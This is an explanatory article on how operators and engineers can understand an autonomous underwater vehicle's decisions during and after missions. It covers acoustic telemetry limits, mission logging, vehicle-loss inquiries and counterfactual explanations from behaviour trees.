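# Explaining an autonomous vehicle's decisions to its operator, during and after a mission

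## Supervising a vehicle that cannot be seen

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an uncrewed vehicle that carries out missions underwater without continuous human control. Energy companies, navies and scientists use AUVs to map the seabed, inspect pipelines and look for objects such as unexploded mines. An operator on a boat or ashore supervises each mission and can abort it or redirect the vehicle. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so once the vehicle dives, it and the operator communicate by sound, over a link too slow for live camera or sonar pictures.

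The autonomy software that runs the vehicle chooses among behaviours, which are named units of action such as survey, transit or avoid obstacle, and can change its choice as conditions change. An operator can look for the reason for a choice during the mission or after it. In-mission interrogation means questioning the system about its state, actions and reasons while the mission runs. It depends on telemetry, the data that the vehicle sends back during the mission. Post-mission analysis means reconstructing what the vehicle did, and why, from its records. The main record is the mission log, which is fuller than the telemetry but stays on board, so people normally read it after recovery.

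Most subsea work avoids this difficulty because a human pilot steers the vehicle. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of over 75% for the share of subsea deployments that are teleoperated in this way. Because an AUV steers itself, its operator lacks a pilot's first-hand knowledge of why the vehicle turned.

### One survey, from plan to recovery

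*Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes how an operator plans a mission with Neptune, autonomy software from SeeByte, a company that employs some of the paper's authors. The operator sets objectives and leaves the route to the software. An objective might be an area to cover in a search pattern while the sensors record, or a suspected mine that the vehicle should revisit and examine. From these the software calculates a rehearsal track for each vehicle and draws it on a map. The track is provisional, although it looks like an itinerary. The operator can accept the result or move objectives from one vehicle to another, then uploads the plan and releases the vehicles.

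*A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) reports trials in a Scottish sea loch. The vehicle, an IVER-3, was 2.1 metres long and 14 centimetres across, with a side-scan sonar as its main sensor. Its mission plan had only a launch point, a small survey area and a recovery point. One team uploaded the plan and launched the vehicle from a small boat. The operator sat in a control room at a different site, on shore. That site had no acoustic modem, so an uncrewed surface craft relayed messages between the underwater sound link and WiFi. The operator could start the mission, follow it on a map, type questions into a chat window and order the vehicle to abort and go to the recovery point. Reaching this stage took six days of trials spread over about six weeks.

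An IVER-3 can run for 8 to 14 hours at 2.5 knots, so a longer survey could take up the operator's whole working day. Throughout that time, the vehicle is what *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) calls "a moving dot on a screen". Someone standing beside a robot can learn a good deal from its posture and surroundings, but the dot shows only a position, which may be out of date. No one can read the full log until the boat crew has the vehicle back on deck.

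### Why the vehicle leaves the rehearsed track

Wind and currents may differ from what the plan assumed. The sensors may detect a new point of interest, which the software then adds to the mission as another objective. A vehicle working on an objective can also create a temporary exclusion zone around it, which the other vehicles then have to account for. Any of these changes can make the provisional division of labour a poor one, and Neptune allows a vehicle to abandon it and take up a different objective.

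An operator might assign the northern area to one vehicle and the southern area to another. If a current slows the first vehicle, the software may swap their areas, and on the map both vehicles then appear to be heading to the wrong place. In their account of the loch trials, Robb and colleagues single out this kind of reassignment as a reason to doubt that a mission is going to plan, since it can override an allocation the operator made by hand.

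Routine navigation can look just as odd to someone who sees only the first half of a manoeuvre. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that finishes a survey and sets off for its next waypoint. On the way, the software activates a GPS behaviour to correct the vehicle's estimate of its position. The vehicle breaks off the transit, surfaces, waits for a satellite fix and then resumes.

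A vehicle's movement often doesn't reveal the reason for it. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a scenario, shown to AUV specialists, in which an operator asks mid-mission why the vehicle is spiralling up. From the information available, the vehicle could be taking a GPS fix before a survey or moving to its safe transit depth of five metres. The first explanation becomes clearly better only later in the mission. Inaction can be equally puzzling. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) includes an exchange about a vehicle that has gone some time without a GPS fix. The vehicle has no permission to take fixes on that leg, but the gap might suggest a fault.

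Sometimes the display is at fault. In the loch trials, the real vehicle's messages were formatted differently from those of the simulator the team had used to develop the chat software, and the mismatch affected the vehicle's GPS location.

### The needless abort

Researchers in this field often justify their work by the consequences of misreading such events. Gavriilidis and colleagues argued in 2022 that a gap between what operators expect and what the vehicle does lowers trust and leads to unnecessary interruptions. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023), Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues wrote that valid behaviour may confuse an operator and end in an aborted mission. Robb and colleagues also want to prevent "unnecessary costly aborts". None of them reports how many such aborts occur or what one costs. The claim deserves some weight because they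 work closely with a company that makes the software and presumably hears from its customers, but they present it as a reason for the research rather than a finding.

Even sensible operators are likely to abort some surveys needlessly. Let C be the cost of abandoning a survey, L the cost of losing the vehicle, and p the probability the operator assigns to losing the vehicle unless it comes home now. If aborting would save the vehicle, it has the lower expected cost whenever p is greater than C/L. For example, if a lost vehicle costs as much as fifty lost surveys, any suspicion above 2% justifies aborting. An operator who cannot tell a GPS fix from a fault will therefore abort quite often, and most of those aborts will turn out to have been unnecessary even though the operator reasoned soundly.

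An explanation helps by changing p, and it should do so only when it separates the harmless case from the dangerous one. An interface that answered "GPS fix" every time a vehicle rose would end necessary aborts as well as needless ones, so fewer aborts would not by themselves show that explanations were helping.

### Abort, repair, account

The operator has to decide whether to continue or abort the mission using whatever telemetry has arrived. An incomplete explanation can still be useful, as long as it distinguishes a fault from a change of plan and arrives while the operator can still act. If two reasons for the vehicle's behavior remain possible and both are harmless, the operator need not work out which is correct.

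After recovery, engineers must instead decide what, if anything, to repair. They can wait for the log, but they need to find the component responsible and judge whether the problem will recur. In the loch trials, for instance, the chat software was written on the assumption that vehicles were always reachable by WiFi, as they had been in simulation. Fixing this meant changing the interface code, and the vehicle itself needed no repair. When a valid behaviour has alarmed an operator, the right response may be to retrain the operator or redesign the display. If a learned model produced the wrong behaviour, the model may need retraining.

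Accounting for an accident involves people who took no part in the mission. Gavriilidis and colleagues cite IEEE P7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which distinguishes groups of stakeholders, from expert operators to lawmakers and the general public, who need different information. They give accountability as a reason for explanation, though their method addresses the vehicle's choice of behaviour, not how to conduct an inquiry. An inquiry would have to establish what caused the vehicle's decision, since relying on a reason that is only plausible might lead it to blame the wrong party. It would also need to establish what the operator's screen showed at the time, because operators remain accountable for tasks in which they take less and less part, as Robb and colleagues note in *Keep Me in the Loop*. Any explanation the system gave during the mission is also evidence,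 whether or not it was correct, because the operator may have acted on it.

### Situation awareness and mental models

A supervising operator needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) identifies three levels in the usual definition, which comes from Mica Endsley: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. In the survey, an operator at the first level reads that the vehicle was at 16 metres and is now at five. At the second, the operator understands that it is coming up for a position fix. At the third, the operator expects it to resume its transit and can say roughly when it should reach the survey area. When the vehicle is under water, all three levels depend on reports that may be old, so an operator can understand what it was doing some minutes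 ago and be wrong about what it is doing now.

Operators' questions fit these levels fairly well. *The ORCA Hub* (Hastie, Lohan and colleagues, 2018) lists the questions that a British research programme on offshore robots wanted its machines to answer. The answers to "What are you doing?" and "What do you see?" give the operator the elements. The answer to "Why did you do that?" explains their meaning, and the answer to "What if you do this instead?" provides a projection.

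A mental model is the operator's internal picture of what the vehicle does and how it works. A 2020 paper by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues calls the first kind of understanding functional and the second structural. For example, knowing that AUVs surface for GPS fixes is functional, while knowing which conditions trigger a fix is structural. Operators often did not design the vehicle and have to form this picture from the system's outward behaviour. Citing the psychologist Donald Norman, the paper adds that mental models can be incomplete, unstable and even contradictory.

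Situation awareness concerns the current moment in a mission, while a mental model carries over from one mission to the next. A faulty mental model undermines situation awareness because it will lead the operator to misread accurate data. In the surfacing example, Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that an experienced operator could think of several reasons for each change of behaviour, while a novice might not manage even a guess. The experienced operator has better candidate explanations but still needs information from the vehicle to choose among them.

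Hastie, Liu and Patron compared two interfaces for an AUV in *Trust Triggers for Multimodal Command and Control Interfaces* and found that perceived trust was related to how clear the user's mental model was. But a clear model can still be wrong, and trust based on it would then be misplaced.

### Post-mission and post-hoc

"Post-hoc explanation" is a method in which a separate procedure explains a decision after it has been made. The procedure can run during the mission, even seconds after the decision, so a post-hoc explanation is not necessarily "post-mission", which means after the vehicle has finished.

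Post-hoc explanations can be designed for use during a mission, as in the system that Gavriilidis and colleagues presented in 2023. A listening program collects the vehicle's state as the plan unfolds. A model trained to imitate the autonomy software predicts which behaviour is active, and a further step estimates which features of the state contributed most to that prediction. The explanation is post-hoc because these added components generate it. Their 2022 design placed the components ashore, where they would work in real time from whatever data the vehicles made available.

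Post-mission analysis can also be done without post-hoc explanation. If the autonomy software logs the rule that triggered each behaviour, an engineer can read that entry a week later. Waiting until the vehicle is recovered gives the analyst more data, but an explanation produced by imitating the software is still not a record of what the software did.

### The road operator's better view

Much of the research on remote supervision concerns driverless road vehicles. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes definitions of remote driving and remote assistance from the standards body SAE. In remote driving, a person performs some or all of the driving in real time. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation it cannot manage, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. The AUV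 operator's job is closer to remote assistance.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, describe how a request for remote assistance unfolds. The vehicle first stops safely. The assistant then interprets a traffic light or confusing lane markings, or suggests waypoints past roadworks, and the vehicle continues. This sequence is not in dispute, but the paper's ranking of remote assistance against remote driving calls for caution, because Hans works for Vay, a remote-driving company, and the paper treats assistance as something of a last resort. Remote driving needs cameras and a stable wireless connection. Assistance can tolerate a slower connection and more delay, but a person reading a traffic light for the vehicle still needs to see it. Wireless coverage on land also has gaps, but they are far less limiting than the permanent constraint of an acoustic link.

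The road assistant therefore starts with a stationary vehicle, a request for help and a picture of the scene. An AUV's interface may raise an alert for a fault or a low battery, but a valid change of plan is neither, so the operator may have to notice it unaided while the vehicle keeps moving. The picture matters most, because an assistant who can see the roadworks already knows why the car stopped and may only need to learn how the software classified the cones. The AUV operator cannot see the obstacle, the current or the new sonar contact, so an explanation has to describe the circumstance as well as the reason for responding to it.

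## What the vehicle records and what reaches the operator

An explanation of what an AUV did can draw only on what its sensors detected and its software saved. Sensor readings go to the mission log and to the operator's screen, and some information is lost on the way to each.

### From sensor to mission log

*Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) and investigations of the ice–ocean interface* (Dowdeswell, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes how Autosub2, a 6.7-metre British research AUV, avoided collisions in polar waters. A forward-looking echo sounder measured the distance to whatever lay ahead. If an object kept closing and came within 100 metres, or if the vehicle had less than 50 metres of water to operate in, the software abandoned the planned track. The vehicle retraced its path for 1 kilometre, then tried again up to 500 metres to one side, with wider safety margins above and below.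 If it met an obstacle again, the software picked a new sideways offset at random and repeated the manoeuvre. Off northeast Greenland, the vehicle needed three attempts to get past an iceberg whose keel reached 30 metres down.

Suppose an engineer later wants to know why the vehicle turned back. The echo sounder reduced each echo to a distance, which lost the object's shape. The software then reduced a series of distances to a yes or a no. A log might keep the distances, the yes, or only the turn that followed. If it keeps only the turn, the engineer cannot distinguish an iceberg from a false echo, and no later analysis can recover the discarded distances.

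A vehicle often keeps several logs. Two of Autosub2's sonars wrote to their own internal drives, while most other instruments wrote to a central logger in a proprietary format that engineers had to translate into text. The logger's clock could drift by ten seconds in twelve hours, enough to misplace a reading by 17 metres at the vehicle's usual speed of 1.7 metres per second. Late in one cruise, the team realised that the mapping sonar was still stamping its data with its own clock. The IVER-3 in the Scottish loch trials was similarly divided. Neptune ran on a second, "backseat" computer, which sends instructions to the vehicle's own controller, so a decision and the manoeuvre that carries it out can end up in different files.

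Even a tidy event log can omit the reason for a decision. In logs from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI, 2025), each entry has a time, the component that wrote it, a severity level and a short message. On 11 April 2025, one vehicle logged that its drop weight, the ballast an AUV releases to float up in an emergency, was missing. Just under nine seconds later, a self-test component logged an "environmental failure" and aborted the mission. That entry gives a pressure of 14.4 psi (about normal air pressure), a humidity of 42% and a temperature of 24 °C, but omits the limits. None of these values would alarm an outsider, so a reader can't tell which was out of range, or whether the missing weight had anything to do with the abort. If the two messages had come from computers whose clocks differed by ten seconds, the log could also have shown them in the wrong order.

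### From sensor to control room

Telemetry carries only selected data. Before one mission, Autosub2 sent its support ship fourteen numbers, including depth, height above the seabed, heading, speed, distance to go, battery voltage and the angle of the stern plane, the surface that controls pitch. These were enough to check the vehicle's health, but the telemetry included no sonar image and no reasons for the vehicle's actions.

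In the loch trials, a small computer on the surface relay repacked each message before passing it on, and an antenna mast with a booster carried the WiFi signal to the control room. There the chat software regularly copied the latest data from Neptune into a database on shore, which it used to answer the operator's typed questions. Repeating a question would therefore return the same value until another message arrived from the vehicle.

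Acoustic communication is also unreliable. Robb and colleagues put the range of a typical commercial acoustic modem at several kilometres in good conditions, and note that messages can collide. Communication may also interrupt the survey. One of Autosub2's sonars interfered with acoustic messages, so the team switched it off whenever the ship and vehicle exchanged them, which left gaps in the seabed data.

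A surface relay lets an operator follow a mission from farther away. Several relays spread over an area improve the chance that at least one will receive a given message, and a mobile relay can follow the vehicle. Relays don't make the underwater link faster, though. The relay is also one more vehicle to manage. In the trials, someone had to control it from a separate laptop with separate software.

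### What fits through the link

The modems in the loch trials could send up to 13.9 kilobits per second, and the team set their maximum range at 3,500 metres. The time for a message to arrive is

t = S/R + d/c

where S is its size in bits, R the data rate, d the distance and c the speed of sound in seawater, about 1,500 metres per second. At 3,500 metres, the second term is 2.3 seconds, so a question and its answer spend 4.7 seconds in the water however short they are. A radio signal would cover the same distance in about 12 microseconds.

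The table gives the first term, S/R. All the file sizes are assumptions. The full image is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels at one byte per pixel, and the thumbnail is 100 by 100. The last column shows S/R at a tenth of 13.9 kilobits per second, because that rate is a maximum.

| What the vehicle sends | Assumed size | At 13.9 kbit/s | At 1.39 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short status message | 64 bytes | 0.04 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
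| Sonar thumbnail | 10 kilobytes | 5.8 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Full sonar image | 1 megabyte | 9.6 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Mission log | 1 gigabyte | 6.7 days | 67 days |

These figures leave out error correction and repeated messages, so real transfers would take longer. At 2.5 knots, the vehicle would travel about 740 metres while sending one full image at the top rate, and the transfer would delay status messages unless the software interrupted it. Sending the log would take far longer than the vehicle can run.

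One byte can distinguish 256 reasons for a change of behaviour, and including it in a status message would add less than a thousandth of a second. So if an operator can't find out why the vehicle is rising, it is probably because nobody included a reason code in the message, not because the data rate is too low. The evidence behind the reason is too large to send as quickly. An operator can receive "obstacle ahead" almost at once but may have to wait ten minutes, or until recovery, to see the echo that triggered it.

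Dropouts leave the map out of date. If the vehicle reports once a minute and two reports in a row fail to arrive, the position on the map is three minutes old just before the next report, and the vehicle has moved about 230 metres. During the gap, the map looks the same whether the vehicle is travelling normally, has stopped or has a broken modem. Showing the age of each reading would at least let the operator see the gap.

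### What a later explanation needs

Engineers have to decide what to log before they know which decisions someone will question. The iceberg manoeuvre shows what a useful record contains and which question each missing item would leave unanswered.

| Item in the record | In the iceberg case | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the software perceived them | Distances from the echo sounder | What did the vehicle react to? |
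| Active goal | The survey leg and next waypoint | What was it meant to be doing when it turned? |
| Options considered | Turning back, the only response available | Why did it turn back and not climb? |
| Option chosen | Turn back, then pass at a particular offset | Did it choose the new track or drift onto it? |
| Software version and settings | The program, with its limits of 100 and 50 metres | Did it follow its rules, and would it do so again? |
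| Synchronised time | One clock for sonar, decision and rudder | Did the echo come before the turn? |

The vehicle has to record the inputs its software received, including any that were wrong. If an analyst corrects the positions after recovery and keeps only the corrected track, a reasonable response to a bad reading will look like a mistake.

Autosub2's designers kept its avoidance system simple and gave it a single response, so it had no rejected alternatives to log. Neptune compares alternative allocations when it reassigns survey areas, and the record would need to include those allocations and their scores to explain a swap. Without them, an engineer can confirm that the swap happened but can't tell which alternatives the software rejected or why.

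The log must also hold the random offset or the random number that produced it. An engineer who has the inputs and the program can usually run a decision again and get the same result, but without one of these values, a second run could send the vehicle to the other side of the iceberg.

Software versions matter when interpreting a log because teams change programs between dives. On 11 February 2005, Autosub2 dived and immediately headed north because someone had compiled and loaded the wrong version of the mission script. A timeout brought the vehicle back to the surface an hour later. Over the next day, the engineers changed the altitude-control software twice. Anyone reading a log from that period alongside the wrong version of the code could easily blame a fault that the team had already fixed.

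Commercial products do more to show operators what happened than to explain why. Abdullah and colleagues compared twelve control interfaces and found that six offered mission replay, none of them open source. Only three of the six also offered fault diagnosis, and the evidence for that feature came from demonstration or promotional videos. The review suggests adapters that would convert different vehicles' telemetry and logs into common formats. Closed protocols may make this difficult, and an adapter can't supply data that the vehicle never logged.

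### Recorder rules on the road

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, 2017) argues that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could discover how and why a robot caused an accident. The proposal has no legal force, but it comes closest to the record set out above because it covers the internal states behind a decision as well as the resulting movement.

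IEEE 7001-2021, the published version of the P7001 transparency standard, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each group of stakeholders, including accident investigators. A buyer can demand a certain level, and an assessor can check whether a system reaches it. The standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer can ignore it unless a customer or regulator requires it.

UN Regulation 157 is binding where governments apply it, but its purpose is narrower. It requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a data storage system that logs events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and severe failures. Each entry has a date, a time and, where appropriate, a reason, and the software version must be identifiable. These records can settle whether the driver or the system was in control. They would do less to explain why the system braked, because the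 regulation doesn't require a log of the objects the system detected or the options it rejected.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. They require a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and keeps them available for oversight, according to UN News (2026). Reports disagree on when the rules take effect, possibly because the forum adopted two instruments, a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly one month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 in its summary.

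The details of the recorder were still under discussion that year. *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), from the vehicle regulation tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a February meeting of the UN working group on recorders. The group approved definitions for detected objects, so the record would include part of what the software perceived. It did not settle whether storage must resist fire. A proposal to amend the draft rules, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. In May the group was still planning guidance on what "readily accessible" data means.

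Car-parts suppliers object to the scale of the requirement. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that excessive data retention could raise cloud storage costs. CLEPA represents companies that would bear some of those costs, but its concern about proportion is fair, because keeping everything is expensive and someone has to choose what to keep.

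Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is drafting mandatory standards that build on the global regulation. They will cover Level 3 systems, which can hand control back to a driver, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their operating limits. The ministry announced more detailed technical requirements and better user training, but gave no specifics about recorders.

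None of this binds the builder of an AUV. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the new UN Regulation as number 185 and its scope as road vehicles, from light four-wheelers to buses and lorries. Copying its recorder would also be a mistake if that meant keeping only the seconds around an impact, because an AUV's navigation can go wrong hours before it hits anything. An AUV's recorder may also stay at the bottom of the sea, whereas an investigator can usually reach a crashed car.

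### Autosub2

On 16 February 2005, Autosub2 dived beside the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica and circled while the team on the ship checked its telemetry. The stern plane was at almost 11 degrees, which seemed a little high. The team asked for another reading, which was about 4 degrees, and sent the start command at 07:48. The vehicle acknowledged the command and headed under the ice. The team received no more telemetry, which they expected once the vehicle had turned away. They followed its emergency beacon, which normally chirped every ten minutes, until 08:28 and then took the ship away for other work.

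When the team came back, six hours after the start, the beacon was chirping once a minute. By timing the chirps from three positions, they placed Autosub2 17.5 kilometres from its starting point and about 200 metres to the side of its planned track. Five days later it had not moved, within the error of the measurement. The team therefore knew that Autosub2 had probably been following its route before it stopped, but they could narrow down when it stopped only to a period of more than five hours.

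The beacon could not reveal why. As Dowdeswell and colleagues explain, a critical failure and a catastrophic loss of power would both release the beacon and start the one-minute chirp. In terms of probability, the odds of an abort against a power loss after hearing the beacon are

prior odds × P(chirp | abort) / P(chirp | power loss)

If an abort and a power loss would each almost certainly produce the chirp, hearing it barely changes the odds between them. A different chirp interval for each would have let the operator tell them apart, using almost no extra bandwidth. A few more bits could have given the reason for an abort.

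Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, attributes the loss to a technical failure on the vehicle but concludes that nobody could identify the cause without recovering it. The inquiry board judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. It put the chance that the fault came from manufacture or assembly at 52%, from maintenance at 25%, from design at 14%, from operations at 7% and from external factors at 1%.

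Those percentages are expert judgements rather than measurements. Griffiths and Trembanis explain in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* that the inquiry brought experts together to agree on a single group judgement, a method open to group-think. The figures are a reasonable guide to where a team should spend its effort on reliability, but weak evidence about what happened to this vehicle on this dive. The board had stronger evidence for its criticism that the team lacked formal reliability or risk procedures to support design decisions, because it could establish that without the wreck.

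### Ran

Ran, the University of Gothenburg's seven-metre AUV, left even less evidence. The university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* reports that in 2022 Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica over 27 days and returned with detailed maps of the underside of the ice. In early 2024, on the last planned dive of another expedition, it did not appear at its programmed meeting point. The crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing.

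Unlike Autosub2's team, Ran's team had no position for the vehicle. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration quotes the project leader, Anna Wåhlin, as saying that Ran was very likely still under Dotson, the target of its last mission. In the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, she said, "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice." She suspected that Ran had run into trouble and that something had then stopped it from getting out. Her account is consistent with a navigation error, a collision, a mechanical failure or a poor decision by the software. The missed rendezvous shows that the mission failed but provides almost no evidence about which of these was the cause.

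The University of Gothenburg has ordered a replacement for its lost AUV, Ran, for delivery in winter 2026/2027. According to the university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, the new vehicle will have better navigation and more robust decision support in emergencies. Both are sensible precautions under ice, but nobody knows whether either would have saved Ran.

A later British vehicle, Autosub 3, also went missing, in the Celtic Sea. Its emergency beacon gave an estimated position, much as Autosub2's had, but a ship collected the vehicle from the seabed a few weeks later. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* reports that a faulty navigation sensor sent the vehicle in the wrong direction, and that it then hit the seabed and eventually became entangled in a discarded fishing net. Someone who knew only about the net might have blamed bad luck and left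 the faulty sensor in place.

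## Reasons read from the vehicle's own plans and rules

Connecting a vehicle's recorded sensor readings to the behaviour it chose is easiest when people can read the program that made the choice. Software can then trace the program's rules back from an action to the readings that led to it, or rerun the rules with one reading changed. Tracing is usually enough to explain why the vehicle did something, but explaining why it did not do something else usually requires a rerun.

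### A survey interrupted by an obstacle

Many robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and commands. The program works through the tree from the top at regular intervals, and engineers call each pass a tick. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, build their trees from these nodes:

- A condition node checks a fact and returns success or failure.
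- An action node carries out a command and returns success, failure or, while it is still working, running.
- A sequence node runs its children from left to right and stops at the first one that does not succeed.
- A fallback node also runs its children from left to right but stops at the first one that does not fail.

A node that the tick never reaches has the status invalid.

The small tree below is an invented example for a survey vehicle and uses Autosub2's limit of 100 metres. It lists children from top to bottom, where a diagram would show them from left to right.

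- Fallback: run the mission
  - Sequence: avoid obstacle
    - Condition: is an obstacle closer than 100 metres?
    - Action: turn back
  - Sequence: survey
    - Condition: is part of the area still unsurveyed?
    - Action: follow the survey line

The table shows two ticks, one before the vehicle nears an obstacle and one after.

| Node | Nearest echo at 240 metres | Nearest echo at 85 metres |
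|---|---|---|
| Obstacle check | Failure | Success |
| Turn back | Invalid | Running |
| Avoid obstacle (sequence) | Failure | Running |
| Area check | Success | Invalid |
| Follow the survey line | Running | Invalid |
| Survey (sequence) | Running | Invalid |

In the first tick, the avoidance branch fails, so the fallback node moves on to the survey. In the second tick, the avoidance branch is running, which does not count as a failure, so the fallback node stops there. The vehicle leaves its survey line although nothing in the survey branch has changed.

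### What a trace can answer

Han and colleagues developed a simple way to answer questions from a behaviour tree while it runs. For "What are you doing?", their method gives the name of the running node, such as "turn back". For "Why are you doing this?", it gives the name of a node higher in the tree, such as "avoid obstacle". According to LeMasurier (2024), the method sorts a tree into goals, subgoals, steps and actions, so a user gets a short answer first and can ask for more detail.

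If an operator sees the vehicle's dot reverse direction on the map, a short reason such as "Turning back to avoid an obstacle" may be all they need, because it lets them tell a valid manoeuvre from a steering fault. The vehicle could send this reason as a one-byte code.

But the answer leaves out the echo at 85 metres. Some later methods include the conditions an action depends on, or predict what the robot will do next. According to Love and colleagues, none of these tracing methods can explain why something did not happen.

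An operator might ask, "Why did the vehicle turn back and not follow the survey line?" This is a contrastive question, of the form "why A and not B?" Brandao (2021) considers such questions the most relevant to people, and points out that research on route-planning software had mostly explained failures instead. To answer the operator's question, the software has to work out what the tree would have done if the echo had been farther away. Tracing upwards from "follow the survey line" doesn't help, because neither that node nor its parent ran, and the cause is in the other branch.

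### Searching for a change that would have mattered

Love and colleagues automate this step. While the robot runs, their software saves the result of each node and every change in the robot's state variables, such as the echo distance. The software can then reconstruct the situation at any point in the run.

From the tree it builds a causal model, a graph in which arrows lead from causes to effects and a function calculates each effect from its causes. Every node in the tree supplies two variables. E is whether the node ran, and r is the result it returned. An action node that can choose among several commands has a third variable, d, for the command it chose. Many of the arrows follow from the rules of the tree. A first child runs whenever its parent runs. For any later child of a sequence node,

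E(child) = true only if r(sibling to its left) = success

and for a later child of a fallback node, the sibling must return failure.

An engineer has to supply the remaining arrows. These depend on which variables each leaf node reads, which ones it can change, and how the variables affect one another in the world. The model keeps separate copies of a variable for different moments in a tick, so a node can read a value and then change it without creating a loop in the graph.

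The user's question takes the form why(A, B), meaning "Why did A happen instead of B?" A and B must concern the same variable or set of variables and can't both be true. An answer consists of a reason and a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to differ for B to happen.

The software tests each possible reason with the Do operator, a standard tool in causal analysis. Do(X = x′) removes the arrows leading into X, sets X to the new value x′ and recalculates everything downstream. If B results, the original value of X is a reason for A. The software searches only the variables upstream of the question, trying every alternative value of each. If no single change produces B, it tries pairs, then larger combinations up to a fixed limit. It stops at the smallest number of changes that produces B and returns every combination of that size that does so.

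In the survey example, A is "follow the survey line did not run" and B is "follow the survey line ran". These are some of the changes the search would try:

| Change | What follows in the model | Does the survey line run? |
|---|---|---|
| Echo distance from 85 to 150 metres | The obstacle check fails, avoidance fails and the survey starts | Yes |
| Obstacle check from success to failure | Avoidance fails and the survey starts | Yes |
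| Turn back from running to failure | Avoidance fails and the survey starts | Yes |
| Avoid obstacle does not run | It returns invalid, but the fallback node needs a failure to move on | No |
| Area unsurveyed from true to false | The tick still does not reach the survey | No |

From the first row, the operator can learn that the vehicle left its line because the nearest echo was at 85 metres, and that it would have continued if the echo had been at 150 metres. The software tries only selected values of a continuous variable such as distance, so it may give 150 metres when 100 would have been enough.

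The full search finds seven reasons for this tree, and only one, the echo distance, is about the sea. Most of the others restate the path through the program, for example that the avoidance branch did not fail. But the third row would interest an engineer because it reveals a design fault, even though the question was about a manoeuvre that went well. If the vehicle tries to turn back and can't, this tree sends it back to its survey line with the obstacle still ahead.

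If the search stops at the smallest change, it can also miss part of the explanation. Suppose the vehicle had finished its area just as it met the obstacle. Moving the obstacle away would no longer make the vehicle follow the line, because it would have nothing left to survey. Forcing the area check to succeed would still work as a single change, so the search would report that the check had not succeeded and stop before trying the obstacle and the finished area together. The operator would have to ask why the check had not succeeded. No single change answers that question, so the search would go on to pairs and find both causes. Follow-up questions can reach back into earlier ticks in the same way.

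### How well the search works

To test the method, Love and colleagues generated 450 random combinations of a behaviour tree and a simulated world, with up to eight leaf nodes and twelve variables. They ran each combination, changed one variable at the start and ran it again. If the robot behaved differently, the software had to explain the first difference, and it passed if its reasons included the changed variable. The robot's behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons. The software passed all 687 and never took more than 0.37 seconds.

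A larger test simulated a robot that leads people through a memory exercise. Its tree had 33 nodes, and the causal model had 177 variables. Behaviour differed in 196 of 200 cases, and the software again found the right variable in all 196. It took half a second on average and 1.3 seconds at most.

The perfect scores are not very surprising, because the simulations were repeatable. Changing the variable back restores the original behaviour, and an exhaustive search will try that change. The tests show that the software works when the causal model is correct, but not how well it would work on a real robot whose designers had misunderstood something.

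The speed also depends on finding an answer early. A model with 177 variables has up to 15,576 pairs, before counting the values each variable can take, so questions that need two changes could take much longer.

In the memory exercise, the software returned about ten reasons on average and as many as 37. Every one passed the Do test, but an operator deciding whether to abort can't read 37 reasons. Love and colleagues suggest filtering out implausible changes, but did not test the explanations on users.

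Love and colleagues also gave the same information to two language models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models named the changed variable in 6% to 53% of their explanations, depending on the model and the prompt, and took between 2 and 24 seconds on average. With the simpler prompt, the smaller model cited variables that did not exist in 188 of 190 runs. The comparison is weak evidence about stronger language models, because these models are small and each had to do the whole task from a single prompt. Love and colleagues accept that a better design might improve the results.

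Two of the method's assumptions matter particularly at sea. It requires every node to give the same result for the same inputs, so it can't handle a random choice, such as Autosub2's sideways offset, unless it has the logged value. It also relies on the engineer's knowledge of the world. For example, a forward-looking sonar can pick up the seabed when a vehicle points its nose down. If the engineer has included an arrow from pitch to echo distance, the search can return pitch as a reason the vehicle turned back. Without that arrow, the explanation stops at "an echo at 85 metres", and the operator may think the echo came from an iceberg.

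### Planning again with the operator's alternative

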